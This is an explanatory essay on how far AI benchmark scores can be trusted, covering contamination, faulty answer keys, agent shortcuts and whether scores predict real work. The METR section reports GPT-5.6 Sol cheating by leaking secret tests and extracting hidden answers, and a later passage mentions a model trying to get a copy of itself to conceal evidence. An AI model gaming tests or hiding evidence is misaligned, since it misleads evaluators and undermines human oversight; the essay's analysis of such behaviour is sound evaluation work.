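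If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, which left little room for better programming to raise it. A model that had memorised the original fixes could still score higher. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software's developers had added this setting around version 4.1.

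Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the improvement in the best score over the six months. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to try to elicit details of the tasks from other models. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from one original file word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a fix when given little more than the task's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models were trained on some of the solutions, though it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to call the benchmark contaminated, since contamination can make rivals look better, but OpenAI's own model was one of those that reproduced the fixes.

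OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety made the same switch for its public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro as well, after the best score on it had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

For this audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI first ran an automated filter over the whole set, which flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while engineers working in groups of five judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI finally estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

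A score of 80.3 per cent means passing 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105 of them. Some of these passes may have come from good guesses about what the tests required, and others from tests that may have been too lenient. Leniency was the engineers' most common choice of main fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents.

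FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written and reviewed by expert mathematicians, also contained many errors. Epoch AI, which runs it, once estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42 per cent of the problems were ultimately found to have errors. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

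| Benchmark | Problems | Reviewed closely | Faulty | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | 286 | 200 to 249 | 27 to 34% |
| FrontierMath | 350 | not stated | 147 | 42% |

Wrong answer keys in FrontierMath had made models look worse at mathematics than they were. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the corrections raised all the models' scores and left the rankings broadly similar. Epoch AI had already found in January that its software had rejected correct answers to one of the hardest problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 among the models that had solved it.

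A faulty test can therefore understate or overstate progress. Scores may stop rising because the only questions models still get wrong are broken, and they may start rising again because models have learned to give the answers marked correct on those questions.

### Cheating during the test

A model can sometimes score points on a question without answering it, even when the question is new and correct. METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.

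The time horizon measures a system's ability by the length of task it can handle. Testers find out how long each task takes a skilled person, then record how often the system succeeds. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't the time the system itself takes. A system with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or fail at it after three minutes.

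The calculation uses the same kind of curve as item response theory, with the length of a task in place of its difficulty:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

*P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the system's horizon, and *k* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *H* is two hours and *k* is 0.7, the system would succeed on 67 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 33 per cent of four-hour tasks. The tester fits *H* and *k* to the recorded successes and failures.

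METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. That range is wide, but it gives a rough idea of what the model could do. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, however, depended mostly on how METR counted cheating.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one case, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

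| How METR counts the attempts with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the two higher estimates are far beyond anything METR tested. The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

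Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who needs the work done. But it may underestimate Sol's ability, since the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting cheating as success mostly measures skill at exploiting the test.

Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. It also inflates the result if a model cheats more when it is stuck, because the tasks it finds hardest are then dropped. The lowest of the three estimates is the most useful, but even that could be too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

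METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That judgement is reasonable, but METR could not settle the question with the measure it had designed for the purpose.

How often models cheat also depends on the instructions. METR thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect the rate, and ImpossibleBench had already shown how much stricter wording could change GPT-5's behaviour. A horizon measured with one set of prompts may therefore not hold for another, even with the same model and tasks.

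### How widespread the shortcuts are

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in 2,385 records of AI agents' attempts at 15 benchmarks. Their term "protocol validity" means that a system needs the intended ability to get the score. The protocol includes the questions, the files the agent can open, the tools it can use and the feedback it gets.

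A language model judged each record. A record could count as misleading only if there was evidence that the test made a shortcut available, that the shortcut affected the agent's run, and that the grader gave credit for the result. If an agent opened a file of answers but didn't use it, the record would not count. If the grader was faulty, a score could count as misleading even when the agent had done nothing devious.

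The rate ranged from zero to 67 per cent and was highest for Frontier Science, whose questions come from published research. Agents were meant to work out the answers, but many found the original paper and copied from it. The 67 per cent refers only to attempts that passed, which were about half of the total, so the share of all attempts was closer to a third. AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, had a rate almost as high, at 24 of 36.

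These rates can't be averaged into an overall figure for agent benchmarks. Shao and colleagues chose the records for five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, because those records already looked suspicious. Five other sets had no misleading records, but four of those are internal test suites, so outsiders can't easily check them.

Shortcuts can distort scores greatly even where they are rare. WildClawBench gave full marks to an empty submission. In another test, a program had to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The software that generated the data always listed causes before effects, and exploiting this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639.

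### What the defences are worth

Private questions are the most obvious defence against contamination, and GSM1k shows how useful they can be. They are expensive because people have to write and check them, and OpenAI describes privately written tasks with expert grading as resource-intensive. Testers also have to send the questions to the developer whenever the model runs on the developer's servers. Zhang and colleagues believed that developers don't usually train on such data, but held back a few extra problems in case it leaked.

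Keeping a benchmark private means that fewer people can find its mistakes. FrontierMath kept most of its problems private and had errors in 42 per cent of them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of evaluators who hide some or all of their methods. A private benchmark can also be more accessible to one developer than to its competitors. OpenAI helped to pay for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

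Zhang and colleagues chose a good compromise by keeping GSM1k private but promising to publish it in June 2025, or sooner if three open models of different origins scored 95 per cent on it. This would let outsiders check the questions after the test had served most of its purpose.

Generating new questions by computer is cheaper than writing them by hand, but Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the numbers in a question covers only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. A system may also discover how the generator works. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent searched about 200,000 possible starting values for a random-number generator until it found the one in use, which let it predict the best choice in every round. Rewriting questions by hand leaves no generator to discover, but Zhang and colleagues needed 2,108 drafts to get 1,205 usable questions.

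An outside tester has less reason than the developer to flatter a model. METR published results that were awkward for OpenAI, including the model's high rate of cheating. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication, so OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on private information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, and that the public should not rely on the arrangement as formal oversight. Outside testing also requires the developer to provide access, which in this case included the model's private reasoning and a version of the model without some of its usual safeguards.

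Reading the records of what a system did is the best way to catch cheating during a test, but people do it slowly and language models will make mistakes. When Shao and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 53 Frontier Science attempts, it caught 29 of the 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest attempts. It did not flag the three attempts in which the tested model had remembered the material, because remembering leaves no evidence in the record. Reviewing records therefore protects much better against cheating than against contamination.

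It could also become less reliable as models improve. METR was partly reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a future model appeared far better behaved, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. In some of OpenAI's incidents, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on the content of its reasoning, because such training would give the model a reason to hide its intentions there.

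Replacing an old test removes memorised questions and gives scores some room to rise, but it interrupts the record of progress and may introduce new faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and later withdrew the recommendation. New tests also don't stay useful for long. Ulurmak and Kurban report a study in which 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. The share differed surprisingly little by age, at 54.5 per cent for benchmarks over five years old and 42.9 per cent for those under two.

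One way to prevent models from relying on memorised answers is to ask questions that nobody has answered yet. Mathematics suits this approach because, as Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes, software can verify the answers and the hardest problems reach the limits of human knowledge. Automatic checking reduces the need for a trusted answer key. But a model's failure on these problems reveals little about its level, because people haven't solved them either.

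Simple checks on the test itself probably do the most good for the effort they take. Designers can submit an empty file, keep the grading software where the agent can't reach it, and reset everything between runs. The empty file alone would have exposed the fault in WildClawBench. Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the audit whenever the tasks, agents or grading change, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

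### How much of the gain was real

Only some of these cases allow a comparison between a score with the suspected advantage and one without it.

| Case | Score with the advantage | Score without it | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, school arithmetic | 6 points higher than without | over 50% | at least 89% |
| Frontier Science, selected attempts | 0.850 | 0.403 | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | over 270 hours | 11.3 hours | under 5% |
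| Finding causes in data | 0.639 | 0.018 | 3% |
| WildClawBench, empty submission | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Only the first row uses newly written questions. The GPT-5.6 Sol row compares two scoring rules, and the other three compare attempts or set-ups with and without a shortcut. The last four rows are in the table because something had gone badly wrong, so they show how large score inflation can get, not how large it usually is.

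The gains in school arithmetic were mostly real, though seeing the old questions had added a few points to models' scores. Leading models scored nearly as well on fresh questions as on GSM8K, and even Phi-2, one of the more overfitted models, kept about nine-tenths of its score. Models' scores on FrontierMath rose when its problems were corrected.

The rise on SWE-bench Verified is much harder to divide between contamination and real improvement. Models had clearly seen some of the solutions, but OpenAI didn't test them on a matched set of new tasks, as Zhang and colleagues had done for arithmetic. Its audit gives good reason to ignore the last few points, but it doesn't show that the models can't program. Broken tasks can't explain all of the 57-point rise on SWE-bench Pro. Even if a model had gone from failing all 249 of them to passing them all, they would account for only 34 points, leaving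 at least 23 from tasks in which the engineers' review found no fault. Some of those 23 points could still come from contamination, which OpenAI found in a few cases, though these were rarer and milder than on SWE-bench Verified.

On Chatbot Arena, the score gap between the two identical copies was entirely due to luck, but nobody has measured how much of the leading models' advantage was also due to luck. The training experiment suggests that some of that advantage may be specific to the site, since training more than doubled the win rate on requests similar to the site's but had limited benefit elsewhere.

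Benchmarks lose the most validity when they let an agent act. A model that has memorised a few arithmetic problems still has to solve the rest, but an agent that finds the answer file or fools the grader may be able to skip the whole task. A long agent task can therefore be more realistic than an arithmetic test and still give a less trustworthy score, unless someone has checked how the agent got it.

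## Whether battery scores predict performance in real work

A fairly obtained score on a sound test can still poorly predict how a system will do at work. An employer can check an aptitude test by giving it to 200 new staff, withholding the scores from their managers, and comparing the scores with the managers' ratings a year later. If high scorers also do the job better, the test has predictive validity for that job. To check an AI battery, testers would score several systems on each ability, record forecasts of how they will do on tasks outside the battery, and then run those tasks.

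A battery of separate abilities should predict which real tasks a particular system will fail, as well as which systems do better overall. Predicting overall performance isn't enough, because newer systems are better than older ones at almost everything, so their release dates would predict it too. Suppose one system scores high on planning and low on social understanding, and another has the opposite scores. The first should be better at scheduling a building project and the second at calming an angry customer. If the first is better at both, the two scores leave out something important.

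Burnell and colleagues expect scores on their ten faculties to predict performance in real work, for example planning scores to predict performance on long jobs with many steps, but they accept that there is no evidence for this yet.

### Rating tasks and systems on the same scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, built a system to make such forecasts. They first rate each question on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high). Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

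As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could answer a question at level 3, one in 1,000 at level 4, and one in 10,000 at level 5. Zhou and colleagues haven't calibrated these levels by testing people, and one of their examples fits badly. They suggest that a false-belief puzzle, such as working out where Sam thinks the ball is, may be at level 4 for modelling other minds, but most five-year-olds can solve it.

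GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of 900, its ratings agreed well with those of human raters, although these were five of the paper's co-authors.

Zhou and colleagues then estimate a system's level on each scale. For natural science, they take the questions on which no other demand is higher than the natural-science demand, work out how often the system succeeds at each level, and fit an S-shaped curve. As in item response theory, the system's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. They put Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, at 4.3. It got 62 per cent of these questions right. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times in the set would lower that score to below 40 per cent, but the ability estimate would stay at 4.3. The estimate also doesn't depend on which other systems the researchers tested, unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

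Estimates above 5 are less reliable. The battery has few questions that hard, so the researchers add an assumed point of zero successes at level 20 to the curve and give it half the total weight.

The scales can help explain why a system's scores vary. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales, but its scores varied widely across four benchmarks used to test reasoning.

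| Benchmark | Score | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Typically 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for logic |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard, otherwise similar |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more science |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Around 4, and sometimes 5, for reasoning |

The ratings suggest that the model scored slightly lower on GPQA than on OlymMATH Easy because it lacked some of the scientific knowledge, not because it reasoned worse. A reader could not tell this from the scores alone.

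### How good the forecasts are

Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each of 15 models to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, based on the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They judged these predictions by AUROC, which is the chance that the program rated success as more likely on a randomly chosen question the model got right than on a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1.

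The researchers compared this program with two others that used the question's text. One was a language model they had trained to make forecasts, and the other used standard numerical representations of the words.

| Questions to forecast | Ratings | Trained language model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
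| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings had no advantage on familiar tasks but predicted performance better on unfamiliar ones, which matter most to someone deciding whether to give a system a new job. On new benchmarks, the predicted probabilities were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

The method works less well for the strongest models than the averages suggest. On new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. The trained language model scored 0.70 for o1. Zhou and colleagues plausibly attribute the weaker result to a shortage of very hard questions. Today's leading systems have much more in common with o1 than with GPT-4o, so the method needs harder questions before anyone relies on it for these systems.

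Each forecasting program learned from thousands of a model's right and wrong answers rather than directly from its 18 ability scores, and the answers contain far more information. The results are therefore good evidence that the ratings capture what makes questions hard, but weaker evidence that a short list of ability scores would forecast equally well.

The new tasks also weren't much like a job. The questions were all text. Most professional work includes tasks with long answers and tasks with several valid answers, but the researchers left these out because software couldn't grade them reliably.

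### Testing the work itself

Another approach is to test systems on real work instead of separate abilities. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, used tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own line of work, and experts then compared the models' finished work with that of professionals. In October 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best models were approaching the experts in quality and that performance had been improving roughly linearly.

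The same month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a much less favorable result. The test uses 240 freelance projects in fields including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* gives the total work time as over 6,000 hours, so an average project took about 25 hours and cost $600.

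An AI agent has to do the whole project. Human evaluators then compare the result with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, one of the researchers, says in HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that nobody will pay for a window design with the wrong dimensions, however attractive it is.

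The table combines launch scores from United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* with later scores from Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reposts the Center for AI Safety's announcement.

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, at launch | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, at launch | 2.1% |
| Manus, at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with Claude Cowork | 4.17% |
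| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The launch scores show a floor effect. Manus led GPT-5 by only two of 240 projects, so the ranking meant little. The rise to 16.1 per cent, which Import AI (2026) dates to July 2026, is too large to be chance. But the last three models had better harnesses than earlier systems, which may explain part of the rise.

### Why the two tests disagree

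A system can score close to expert level on GDPval and near zero on the Remote Labor Index, and both results can be correct. Differences in task length alone could produce a large gap. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of getting each hour of work right, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job. It would succeed on 90 per cent of one-hour tasks but only about 7 per cent of 25-hour projects (0.9^25 ≈ 0.07). Real agents can correct some mistakes, and some mistakes don't matter, but longer jobs still give them more chances to fail.

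The kind of work differs too. Many of the freelance projects involve three-dimensional models, video or sound, so a system that writes excellent reports may fail them because it can't see errors such as a staircase that ends in mid-air. GDPval covers a broader range of occupations, where the finished product is often a document or spreadsheet.

The scoring rule can make a large difference even on the same tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of long professional tasks, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a pass rate of 45.9 per cent and a score of 77.4 per cent. The score appears to include credit for partly finished work. That is useful to a company whose staff will finish the job, but the pass rate is a better guide for a company that wants to send the result straight to a client.

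Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index measures the share of all work that AI can do. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are self-contained, and someone has already decided what the client needs. An employee might spend half the week working out what a client needs or waiting for colleagues to reply.

### Code that passes the tests

A benchmark can take its tasks from real work but grade them by a different standard from the one used in real work. SWE-bench Verified uses programming tasks from real projects but grades the code with automatic tests, some of which are faulty. Even a sound test checks only part of what a project needs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, not to set a general standard for solving the problem.

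METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a review of AI-written code by open-source maintainers, who decide which proposed changes their projects accept. METR asked four maintainers, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this human baseline, so a rate of 34 per cent counted as 50 per cent.

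Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than on the tests. Some of the rejected changes were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke something else or didn't fix the original problem.

The comparison with people is still unfair to the models, because human programmers usually revise their work after comments from a maintainer, while the models had one attempt. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR also found weak evidence that scores were rising more slowly by the maintainers' standard, but the difference was no longer statistically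 significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

Employers who want code they can use without further work should therefore expect less than the benchmark score suggests. Those with a programmer who can send the code back with comments might get results much closer to the score, but METR didn't test that.

### More code, but not as much more software

Even code that a maintainer would accept may not lead to a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't, and measured coding activity by the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes.

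Demirer and colleagues found that tools that complete a line of code raised activity by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of versions released to users by 30 per cent. In four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

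They attribute this to weak links, the steps that faster coding doesn't speed up. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and approve the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means one is a poor replacement for the other.

A simplified calculation shows how severe that is. If AI and human effort count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 makes output a generalised mean of the two, with an exponent of −3. Suppose both start at 1, AI effort rises to 2.8 (an increase of 180 per cent), and human effort stays the same:

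output = ((2.8⁻³ + 1⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3) = 1.24

Output rises by 24 per cent, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 per cent. The actual increase in releases was slightly larger, so either the AI and human parts of the work don't count equally or people also did more of their part.

A 30 per cent rise in releases is therefore poor evidence of how well AI can program, because it also depends on how quickly teams change their habits, how many people are free to review code, and how much demand there is for new apps. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, since a team that keeps releasing monthly may put more into each version. Even so, a coding benchmark will predict a company's output poorly if programming was never the bottleneck.

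### Real tasks or ability tests

The case for testing on real tasks is that proxies repeatedly miss problems that appear only in the work itself. The automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified could not show METR whether a maintainer would find the code unacceptable. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent on the CHC-based battery gave little indication that it would complete fewer than 2 per cent of the freelance projects. A company that wants to use an agent for insurance claims should test it on insurance claims, and Burnell and colleagues call such testing "absolutely critical" before deployment.

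Real tasks have drawbacks too. People have to judge the results, which is slow and expensive. METR's four maintainers covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The work also changes over time. METR notes that open-source projects may alter their standards as agents write more of the code. In freelance markets, if clients stop hiring people for simple logos because AI can make them, a new sample of projects will be harder, and the automation rate could fall even as the systems improve.

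Developers can also train models towards real tasks, just as they can towards other tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues published 220 of their tasks and offered a public automatic grader. This helps other researchers, but it also gives developers a convenient target.

The other argument for ability tests is that failing a work project, like failing Nilsson's employment test, doesn't show which ability was missing. GPT-5 might have failed an animation project because it couldn't see its own mistakes or because it lost track of earlier decisions. Both are plausible, given its low scores for visual processing and memory storage.

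Burnell and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. They would use ability tests to explain failures and guide improvements, and real tasks to decide on deployment and predict economic effects. Hendrycks has worked on both kinds of test, co-authoring the CHC-based definition and the Remote Labor Index. The division is sensible for now, but ability tests can explain failures at work only if they measure something that affects the work, and that still needs evidence.

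The 240 freelance projects could help test whether ability scores predict performance in real work. Researchers could rate each project for the abilities it demands, after extending Zhou and colleagues' scales to images, sound and long jobs. They could then use a new system's ability scores to forecast which projects it would complete, and publish the forecasts before running it. They should also make a second set of forecasts using only the hours each project took a professional. If these were just as accurate, the ability scores would have added nothing to the prediction, and there would be little reason to trust them as an explanation of the failures.
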